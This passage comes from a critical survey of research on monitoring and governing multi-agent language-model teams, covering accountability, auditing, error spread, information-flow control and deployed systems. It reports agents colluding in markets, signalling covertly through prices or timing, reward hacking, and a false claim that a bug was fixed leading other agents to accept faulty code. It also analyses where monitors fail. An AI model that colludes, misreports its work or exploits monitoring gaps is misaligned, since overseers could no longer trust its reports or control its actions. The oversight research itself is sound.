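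Another result does show that one kind of protocol must be slow. If two agents learn about each other's beliefs only by random sampling, and those beliefs differ by ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to notice. For a difference of e^(−50), that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in the way people score its work, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many situations. That seems too strong, because beliefs that differ so little give almost the same expected score, and the agents may satisfy the agreement condition without ever finding the difference. The result is more worrying if a rare situation is catastrophic, because averaging gives little weight to the situation that matters most. For such cases, Nayebi's advice is useful. He recommends that supervisors test the most safety-critical situations instead of trying to cover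 everything evenly.

The most doubtful assumption is that supervision requires agreement. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for honest, perfectly rational agents, it can only be harder for real ones. This follows if the goal is still agreement, but a supervisor may have a more modest goal. For example, a reviewer can reject an interface because it stores card numbers, without agreeing with agent 1 or other reviewers about the interface's expected score on every objective. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since everyone might agree on a bad estimate.

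Most of Nayebi's recommendations for getting around the barrier concern the task. They include agreeing on a short list of values, delegating some decisions, revealing objectives gradually and restricting the situations that agents can face. Nayebi does not list a sparse interaction graph, but a team could reduce the number of pairs of agents that must agree by splitting up its objectives so that each needs agreement from only a few agents.

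### Assigning responsibility in a loop

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, preprint, April 2026) studies when responsibility for an outcome can be divided among individuals. It represents people and AI agents as a directed graph, with an edge wherever one's output influences another. A *mixed cycle* is a loop containing at least one person and one AI agent.

The paper defines an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor wouldn't approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Λ is the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in mixed cycles.

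Tibebu and Shemtaga require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- Only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given their own action and information.
- At least one share reaches some minimum level.
- The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that no division can satisfy all four if Λ is above 1 − 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of members in the smallest mixed cycle. Their proof uses an outcome that only the members of this cycle affect, so everyone else's share is 0. They argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because it depends on an AI agent whose choices are partly unpredictable. The shares therefore add up to at most |C| · (1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is above the threshold.

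| Members of the smallest mixed cycle | Highest permitted Λ | Responsibility left over if Λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 3 | about 0.667 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.9 | none |

Small loops therefore have the strictest limits. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formula and the paper's design advice match the table.) The minimum share can lower the limit further. If somebody must bear at least 25% of the responsibility, the limit for a cycle of ten falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

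The bound on foresight is the weakest step in the proof. Suppose an AI agent picks at random between two suppliers, neither of which its supervisor would approve, and the agent's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is then 1, so the bound puts everyone's foresight at 0. But a supervisor who knows how the agent chooses can give each supplier a 50% chance, even without being able to predict which one it will pick. The final bound omits the outcome's ordinary probability, which a formula in the appendix includes.

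Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that responsibility can always be assigned in *feed-forward* systems, which have no loops. Their own axioms contradict this. Suppose an AI agent writes a database update, a person approves it, and there is a 1% chance that it corrupts the data. Neither could foresee the corruption with a probability above 1%, so their shares of responsibility can't add up to more than 2%. The proof for systems below the threshold avoids this problem by assuming that everybody's foresight adds up to at least 100%. That assumption comes from a legal test of causation, but the test concerns what contributed to a harm and doesn't imply that anyone thought the harm was likely.

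The foreseeability axiom is also a poor fit for real organisations. A driver who reads messages at the wheel might have a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone on a given trip. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible for an accident, but the axiom caps the driver's share at 0.01%. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions against that kind of harm, and the answer depends on more than the probability of harm.

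The shares don't have to add up to 1 in practice either. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention *joint and several liability*, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. Employers can also be liable for what their employees do, even if they didn't foresee the particular act. Under the formula, adding seven people who sign off on each decision could turn a loop of three into a loop of ten and raise the limit from 0.667 to 0.9. That design is questionable because more signatures can make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

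Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 artificial systems, and all of them matched the theorem. The simulations couldn't reveal a mistake in the theorem, because they calculated the leftover responsibility with its own formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe them only as a check of internal consistency. The axioms describe a real difficulty, that nobody may have been able to foresee what a team would do, but the paper doesn't establish that mixed cycles cause this difficulty or that it begins at 1 − 1/|C|.

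### What the shape of a graph leaves out

A supervisor often has a diagram of what happened without knowing what any message or file contained. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, a preprint from July, argue that such a diagram can't determine whether agents' work was justified or suitably assigned. They propose a fuller record with three parts:

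- A *cooperation graph* shows agents' actions and the things they produced, such as messages, code and test reports.
- An *obligation graph* lists the pieces of work, their status and who is responsible for each.
- An *audit map* connects the two and stores the evidence for each change in the status of the work.

A monitor is *sound* if it never raises a false alarm and *complete* if it never misses a fault. Two runs show that a monitor can't be both if its only input is the shape of the cooperation graph. In each run, agent 2 edits the web page, runs the tests, receives a report and marks the page as finished. In the first run, the report shows that every test passed. In the second, it shows three failures. Without labels or content, the two graphs are identical, so the monitor must give the same answer for both, and either raises a false alarm about the first run or misses the fault in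 the second. Random guessing doesn't help, because a monitor that raises an alarm with probability p wrongly flags the first run with probability p and misses the fault in the second with probability 1 − p.

This argument is a special case of Ferrando's result about histories that look the same to a monitor. It is hard to dispute because it assumes only that a good run and a bad run can have the same shape, which is true of almost any real workflow. But it rules out only perfect monitoring. If failed runs tend to contain many more repeated exchanges than successful ones, a supervisor could still use the shape to decide which runs to read first.

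The fuller record allows stronger guarantees. A state is *work-sound* if every claim about the work that could affect a later decision has valid evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a team that starts in a work-sound state stays in one, as long as each update comes with valid evidence for everything it changes and keeps every other claim supported. The proof considers one update at a time, so a checker never has to consider every combination of agents' states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whether the work is correct still depends on the quality of the checks. If the tests for the web page miss a bug, the page can be broken even when the record is complete.

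### Checking pairs or checking rules

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) argues that checking agents individually isn't enough, because agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. It proposes a *governance graph* that specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how to record and review evidence.

In a large team, checking each agent against a common set of rules takes far fewer checks than checking every pair of agents. A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so pairwise checking takes O(N²) checks, while individual checking takes O(N). For 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 checks compared with 1,000. These counts don't prove what supervision requires, because the checks needed under either method depend on the kind of harm and the structure of the team.

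Checking pairs of agents can miss harms that only three or more agents together can cause. Suppose a team has a spending cap of $100 and three agents each spend $40. Any two of them spend $80, which is under the cap, but all three spend $120. A team of 20 has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of two or more, so a quadratic estimate of the number of checks can be much too low.

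Counting every pair of agents can also overstate the work of supervision. If no agent affects more than four others, a team of N agents has at most 4N linked pairs, and checking those takes O(N). An orchestrator with 20 independent sub-agents has only 20 links among its 210 pairs. Checking only the linked pairs is enough if the graph of links is accurate and harm can't travel through a third agent. Pierucci and colleagues cite research on agents that hide signals in prices, timing or product descriptions, which would create links missing from the graph.

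Whether the number of checks grows linearly with the number of agents depends on what the rules cover. If each agent may spend up to $40, then 20 agents can all obey the rule and spend $800 between them. A limit on total spending would prevent this, and a single counter could enforce it with one update per purchase. But for a rule about messages, the number of checks depends on the number of messages. If each of N agents writes to every other agent once per round, they send N(N − 1) messages, so the number of checks is quadratic again.

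Someone also has to verify that the rules prevent the harm when every agent follows them. This requires checking the whole team, which can be PSPACE-complete even when the agents' programs are fixed. Leaving this step out of the comparison understates how much work the rules require.

Rules can also fail to cover the behaviour that matters. Pierucci and colleagues point to market studies in which language-model agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. A rule against discussing prices wouldn't necessarily stop this, since sellers can watch each other's prices and learn that undercutting leads to retaliation. Every agent would pass its check while customers paid more. Pierucci and colleagues want penalties that make competing the better choice for each agent, but an enforcer would still have to examine the agents' combined behaviour to recognise collusion, for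 example by comparing market prices with costs.

### Feedback loops as a help and a hazard

The four arguments value different kinds of structure, and they treat loops in quite different ways.

| Argument | Structure that helps | Role of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Nayebi) | Few objectives, shared initial beliefs, few possible situations | The protocol needs them, because every agent must be able to reach every other |
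| Responsibility (Tibebu and Shemtaga) | No mixed cycles, or only long ones | Mixed cycles can make responsibility impossible to assign |
| Auditing (Zhang and colleagues) | Links between actions, work and evidence | The graph has none, because repeated actions become new nodes |
| Rules (Pierucci and colleagues) | Enforceable roles, records and penalties | Repeated interaction can lead to collusion |

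The first two rows have conflicting implications for one-way pipelines. Nayebi's protocol can't bring the agents in such a pipeline to agreement, because the last agent can't send information to the first. Tibebu and Shemtaga classify the same pipeline as always governable.

Direct supervision sharpens this conflict. A supervisor who watches an agent and can correct it forms a mixed cycle of two, which has the lowest limit in the accountability model, though close supervision can partly compensate by reducing the agent's autonomy and so lowering Λ. Removing the supervisor's ability to send corrections would eliminate the loop but also much of the oversight, so a rule to avoid loops would be bad advice for a team whose agents need correcting. The model also leaves out loops that contain only AI agents, where the collusion that worries Pierucci and colleagues could develop.

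Whether a loop exists can depend on how someone draws the graph. If a reviewer comments on an agent's draft and then approves the revised version, the two form a loop in Tibebu and Shemtaga's graph. In the cooperation graph of Zhang and colleagues, the same events form a chain of draft, comments, revision and approval. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing loops by not letting agents adapt to reviewers' responses within the same "decision epoch". An agent that revises its draft the morning after receiving comments is in a loop with its reviewer if an epoch lasts a week, but not if it lasts an hour. The length of an epoch can therefore change whether the theorem applies, even when the agent and the reviewer do the same things.

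## Experiments on how the arrangement of language-model agents affects errors and monitoring

Experiments can show whether an orchestrator or a reviewer really catches other agents' mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- one agent working alone
- an *independent* team, in which a final step joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them
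- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results, and the other agents can't talk to each other
- a *decentralised* team, in which every agent can talk to every other and they debate in rounds
- a *hybrid* team, which adds some direct channels to the centralised one

The main experiments used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and teams of up to four agents. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team. In financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

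| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

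Decentralised teams did better than single agents on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Over all six benchmarks, teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but this average doesn't show how much the difference varied by task.

Kim and colleagues think the main difference between tasks is whether they split into parts that agents can do at the same time. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess its operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

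The single agent's higher starting point in PlanCraft doesn't explain the loss, because single agents did about as well on software and office tasks, where centralised teams lost only 1% to 3%. But the evidence about splitting comes mostly from reading the logs. Kim and colleagues also calculated a score meant to reflect how much a task's steps depend on each other, but it is nearly the same for financial analysis (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42).

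Coordination also leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Trials used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which a single agent spread over 7.2 turns (about 670 per turn) and a hybrid team over 44.3 turns (about 110 per turn). But it isn't clear that single agents and teams had equal resources. Single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams, with almost the same success rate. If these figures are right, the teams used many more tokens in total, perhaps because messages didn't count as reasoning.

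Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They describe this threshold as their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The term for the threshold effect, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, wasn't significant at the 5% level in either of their two stricter tests. The success rate by itself stayed significant in both, but this mostly shows that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent. The threshold did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but each of those results comes from only 20 tasks.

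### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors cannot be ratios of task failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. The overall success rates imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, centralised teams 1.01 times and decentralised teams 0.98 times.

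The larger factors come from counting tokens in the agents' logs. Kim and colleagues say these factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. But independent teams have the highest factor, which is odd because their members never communicate and had no coordination failures. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, the factor by itself didn't significantly predict success.

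Their classification of errors is more informative:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Leaving out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical mistakes | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

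Teams whose members check each other's work make fewer of the first three kinds of error, whether the checker is an orchestrator or another worker. The independent teams were designed to do no checking, and even a majority vote might have helped them, so the comparison is better evidence for checking than for having an orchestrator. Too much coordination can also cause errors. Hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%.

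*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theorem about why checking helps. Suppose n agents do separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability p, and a single surviving error ruins the result. If a hub catches each error with probability d, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

A group of four agents that are each wrong 10% of the time fails 34% of the time without a hub. With a hub that catches three in four errors, the group fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent on one subtask.

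*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 and notes that their ratio is about 3.9, which would fit a hub that catches roughly 74% of errors. But the theorem implies that a team of n agents without a hub fails at most n times as often as one agent. For a team of four the limit is 4, so 17.2 must measure something else. The theorem also assumes that errors are independent, but if the agents and the hub are copies of one model, they may make the same mistake, and the hub may be unable to detect it.

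### Teams with a faulty member

To study more directly how errors spread, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced them deliberately. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, they took six existing frameworks with two to five agents each and made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

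Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat teams where agents talk back and forth, and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under the two methods, which doesn't match the 5.5% given elsewhere. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of these drops are mainly of historical interest. The comparison is also confounded, because each structure is represented by two frameworks with their own roles, team sizes and tools. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code, while in the hierarchies a judge or critic saw several agents' answers to the same question. The hierarchies' advantage may therefore come from having several answers, which a team can have without a hierarchy.

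Huang and colleagues also repaired one of the chains without changing its basic shape. A faulty coder had reduced its programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. When they told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message, the score rose to 75.0. This is fairly strong evidence that missing checks caused most of the drop.

A hierarchy can also be vulnerable to faults at the top. In two of the frameworks, Huang and colleagues found that programming scores were four to five points lower when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out. In all six frameworks, a false comment that a bug had been fixed could lead the other agents to accept the code.

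*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found a case where a hub makes things worse. It models an error like an infection. At each step, the error spreads from an agent to its neighbours at a rate β and fades at a rate δ. In the early stages it grows if

β · ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists which agents are connected. For five agents, ρ(A) is 2 in a star and 4 if everyone is connected to everyone. If β and δ were the same in both teams, errors would spread faster in the fully connected one.

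The experiments in *From Spark to Fire* showed the opposite pattern. Errors quickly reached the whole team when agents communicated through a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams. The model can reproduce this because it fits β and δ separately for each topology, but the graph alone wouldn't have predicted it. This may be because a worker in a star hears only the orchestrator's version, while an agent with several neighbours can notice when those neighbours disagree.

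This is consistent with the result that centralised teams make fewer errors. A hub receives every result, so it is well placed to catch mistakes, but it passes any it misses to all the other agents.

### Larger networks

Most of these teams had five agents or fewer. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, each of which could exchange messages only with its neighbours. The networks were of three kinds. One mixed tight clusters with a few shortcuts, another had a few highly connected hubs, and in the third, agents connected to others nearby. There were five tasks, all based on classic problems in distributed computing:

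- choose exactly one leader
- all agree on 0 or 1
- form pairs until no two neighbours are both left over
- choose groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one
- choose coordinators so that every channel has one at one end or the other, with none to spare

The last task, *vertex cover*, also models monitoring. If each coordinator monitors every message it sends or receives, the coordinators together see every message in the network. A star needs one monitor, at the hub. A ring of six agents needs three, and a fully connected team of 20 needs 19.

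A network passed only if all its agents' answers fitted together. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems overall. Nearly all of the stronger models could agree on a number almost every time, but on vertex cover, where agents choose a set of monitors, the best score was 73% and most models scored below 50%. This is probably because agents can agree on a number by copying each other, while choosing a good set of monitors requires neighbours to make different choices.

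Grötschla and colleagues also ran an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on networks of up to 100 agents. Its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero at 100 agents. Some of this decline follows from the scoring, because a network passes only if every agent gives a fitting answer. If each agent independently did so 95% of the time, a network of 16 would pass 44% of the time and a network of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Larger networks also had more rounds of messages, so each agent had to keep track of a longer conversation.

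The transcripts, however, show problems with coordination. Agents sometimes agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. They generally believed what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network. But they also helped each other, for example by pointing out that two other agents had chosen the same group.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But progress on coordination seems uneven. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents that had no chance to agree on a convention, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

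### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

After a failure, a supervisor has to find out where it began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts annotate 184 failures. For each failure, the experts named the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the agents did everything after it correctly.

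That last assumption affects which agent gets the blame. Suppose agent 2 converts a price into the wrong currency at step 3, and agent 3 leaves out a row of the table at step 7. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong. By this definition, only agent 2 caused the failure, so a developer who relied on the label would leave agent 3's mistake unfixed.

Human judgement is a slow and imperfect standard. The annotation took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these through discussion.

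Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model to do the same job: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On logs from a carefully designed system with five agents, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

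False alarms add up when the judge goes step by step, even though this method seems the most careful. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps and the decisive error comes after 50 of them, it has less than an 8% chance of reaching the error without a false alarm.

The reasoning models in this test, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are now well out of date, so the percentages are little guide to what current models can do. Tracing failures was also easier than it would often be in practice, because exactly one agent acted at a time and each log had a single order of events. Logs from parallel agents on different machines may lack that order. The study didn't vary the topology, so it doesn't show whether failures are easier to trace in a star than in a fully connected team.

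### Following sensitive data through a team

Supervisors may also want to control where sensitive data goes. *Information-flow control* does this by labeling data and passing the label on to everything the data might have influenced. A policy can then block risky actions, such as sending an email after reading medical records. The drawback is *label creep*, in which the sensitive label spreads to more and more of the system and the policy blocks harmless work.

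Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how label creep depends on a team's topology. The simulated agents only make tool calls, pass on results and collect labels, without running a language model.

There are two labels, low and high. An agent that receives data takes the more sensitive of the data's label and its own:

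new label = max(old label, label received).

Every agent starts out labeled low. It becomes high when it calls a sensitive tool or receives high data, even if it only forwards that data. It then stays high, because agents have memory and the model has no way to remove a label.

A task consists of tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, and the simulation assigns the calls to agents at random. If two agents have no direct channel, their data takes the shortest route through other agents. Gregory and colleagues compare each topology with a *direct-connection baseline*, which has a channel between two agents exactly when one of them needs a result from the other, so no data passes through an intermediary.

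The experiments use two main measures. The *enforcement cost* is the number of channels, since each one needs monitoring. The *utility loss* is the share of tool calls that either introduce a high label or run while the agent has one. Subtracting the baseline's utility loss gives the *excess loss*, which is the part the topology causes.

In a small example, agent 1 looks up a customer's bank details and sends them to agent 2, which prepares a refund. Agent 3 looks up the shop's opening hours and sends them to agent 4, which updates the website. Each agent makes one tool call.

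With direct channels from agent 1 to agent 2 and from agent 3 to agent 4, the first two calls are high and the utility loss is 50%. If all messages instead go through an orchestrator and the bank details go first, the orchestrator becomes high. The opening hours it forwards are then high too, and so is agent 4's update. The loss is now 75%, of which 25 percentage points are excess. Sending the opening hours first would have avoided the excess loss.

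The main simulation had five agents that call tools, tasks with 20 tool calls, and ten million runs per topology. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess losses were approximately:

| Topology | Excess loss | Channels with 5 agents | Channels with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (with an added orchestrator) | 5 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy (with an added supervisor and two managers) | 4 percentage points | 7 | 22 |
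| Ring | 3 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 10 | 190 |

The shape of each team's graph determines how many channels it has. Only the fully connected team has zero excess loss on every possible task, and its number of channels grows quadratically with the number of agents.

Across nine topologies, Gregory and colleagues found that utility loss tended to fall as *density*, the share of possible channels that exist, increased (rank correlation −0.96). Loss tended to rise with the average distance between agents (correlation up to 0.87), since longer routes pass through more intermediaries.

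The comparison covers only nine graphs, five of them random, with one sample of each random kind. By chance, the graph generated with a 30% probability for each channel had a density of 0.7, and the one generated with a 50% probability had a density of 0.5. Density also doesn't fully explain the excess loss, because the hierarchy is less dense than the star (0.25 against 0.33, counting the added agents) but has less excess loss. This may be because agents under the same manager can exchange data without going through the top of the hierarchy.

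Dividing the 20 tool calls among more agents also reduced the total loss, because each label then affected fewer calls. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents reduced it too. In the star, ring and hierarchy, however, both changes tended to increase the excess loss, because intermediaries still spread the labels.

The results follow from the labelling rule. Real agents might send more or less data than a task needs, and a sensible policy would allow many labelled actions. The utility loss is therefore more useful for comparing topologies than for predicting how much work a real team would lose.

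### Fewer channels or fewer intermediaries

A star arrangement has few channels to watch, and one monitor at the hub can see all the traffic. But almost everything has to pass through the hub, which can spread both mistakes and sensitive labels. If the hub forwarded sealed messages, it would no longer pick up labels from data it couldn't read, but it also couldn't check that data for mistakes. A fully connected team avoids intermediaries but has many channels to watch.

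The number of channels only roughly indicates how much work monitoring takes. A message between two workers crosses two channels in a star but only one when sent directly, which matters if someone has to read each message. The number of channels matters more when each one needs its own permissions, or when agents could use an unwatched channel to coordinate in secret.

The better arrangement depends partly on how many results the agents need from each other. In the simulation, a task with 20 tool calls has about 18 such dependencies on average. With five agents, these involve about eight of the ten possible pairs, so a team with only direct channels is nearly fully connected. With 20 agents, they involve only about 16 of the 190 pairs, so the direct-connection baseline needs fewer channels than the star and still has no excess loss.

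To use this, the developer has to know the dependencies before the work starts. The 16 pairs also differ from task to task, so a fixed set of channels that suited every task would have to be much larger. A system can instead draw a new graph for each task. In *AgentConductor*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to do this for programming problems, with at most 4, 7 or 10 agent calls per attempt depending on the problem's difficulty. If the code fails its tests, the orchestrator draws another graph.

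Wang and colleagues report that their system is up to 14.6% more accurate than the strongest competing method and uses up to 68% fewer tokens. It differs from its competitors in training and feedback as well as topology, so the gains may not come from the topology. A supervisor would also have to track communication channels that change on every attempt.

The effect of topology also depends on how much of the data is sensitive and when agents read it. If all 20 tool calls are sensitive, every topology has a utility loss of 100%. If an agent reads the sensitive records only at the end of the task, there is little work left for the label to affect. Intermediaries do the most harm when a few sensitive items appear early and a lot of ordinary work follows.

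An intermediary is worth this risk when it can recognise a bad result. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams that checked their work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where structured numbers are easier to verify. An intermediary would be less useful for a task such as translation, where Huang and colleagues found that agents often overlooked each other's errors because there was no strict standard of correctness.

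## Reports from deployed multi-agent systems

Researchers running experiments and operators of deployed systems both decide which agents can talk to each other, but deployed agents may also affect each other in ways that nobody planned. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes the *message edges* that a system permits from the messages its agents send. It has a further category for *shared state*, such as a code repository that several agents edit.

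### Parallel research under one lead agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system whose permitted edges form a star. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts several sub-agents, usually three to five. The sub-agents search in parallel and return their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to start more. They can't coordinate with each other. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish, so it can't redirect a sub-agent partway through a search, and one slow search can delay the whole system.

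Anthropic chose this design because nobody can predict the steps of a research task, which rules out a fixed pipeline. Each sub-agent also has its own context window, so the team can read more than a single agent could. On an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

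The drawback is that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times for the single agent). Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing benchmark. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from the star structure. Kim and colleagues, who gave every arrangement the same reasoning budget, found almost no gain from a centralised team on a similar benchmark.

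Anthropic says the design doesn't suit tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which in 2025 included most coding tasks. That judgement may be out of date, since Zhang mentions a later Anthropic post-mortem on sixteen Claude agents that built a C compiler together.

Even in a star, where sub-agents had no channel between them, the value of each one's work depended on what the others were doing, because a repeated search adds little. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions.

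Anthropic's developers found many of these problems by watching simulated runs step by step, but others needed different methods. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and the developers couldn't tell why until they recorded full traces. Human testers noticed that agents preferred websites written to rank well in search engines over better sources such as academic papers.

To protect privacy, Anthropic monitors the pattern of agents' decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' argument about the shape of a graph implies that this monitoring can't catch every fault. For example, it could miss a run that relies on low-quality websites.

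### Many agents writing to one repository

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried having agents of equal standing coordinate through a shared file. An agent had to take a lock before updating the file. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while holding the lock, and others updated the file without taking it.

A single shared lock limits a team's total output, however many agents it has. For example, if each agent needs the lock for 40% of its working time, the team can't do more work than 2.5 agents that never wait.

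Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the hard problems. Agents in the maintenance experiments of Bhustali and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because when several of them could do a job, they had to agree on which one would.

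Cursor gave up the flat arrangement and separated planning from execution. In the new design, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. With hundreds of agents running at once, the system wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor changed its design in stages, without a controlled comparison, so its account is better evidence that the flat team failed than that hierarchy was the only way to fix it.

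In a later project, Jarred Sumner supervised about 50 agent workflows that translated Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In the main stage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he set up four separate working copies of the repository with 16 Claude agents each, and these 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days.

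Each commit went through two adversarial reviews. But the agents weren't allowed to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and when they finished, nothing compiled. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours, working on one crate (a unit that Rust compiles separately) at a time.

There were about three errors per 1,000 lines of the original code. Sumner mentions cyclical dependencies, which are hard to see when reviewing one change at a time because each file can look correct on its own. The compiler checks how the pieces fit together, so it can find connections that are hard to see when the work is divided.

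Translation also suits many agents unusually well because the old program already specifies what each piece should do, so the agents have less to agree on. One engineer couldn't have reviewed the result line by line, which would have taken 149 hours even at one line per second, so Sumner had to rely on automatic checks. A new product usually has fewer of these checks.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic ships the Rust version, but doesn't show that the version is free of rare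 bugs.

### How many failures arise between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in systems that other people had built. Expert annotators read records of 150 runs by popular multi-agent frameworks and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The researchers then used a language model to label failures in more than 1,600 runs.

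| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions, not knowing when to stop |
| Between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, ignoring another agent's input |
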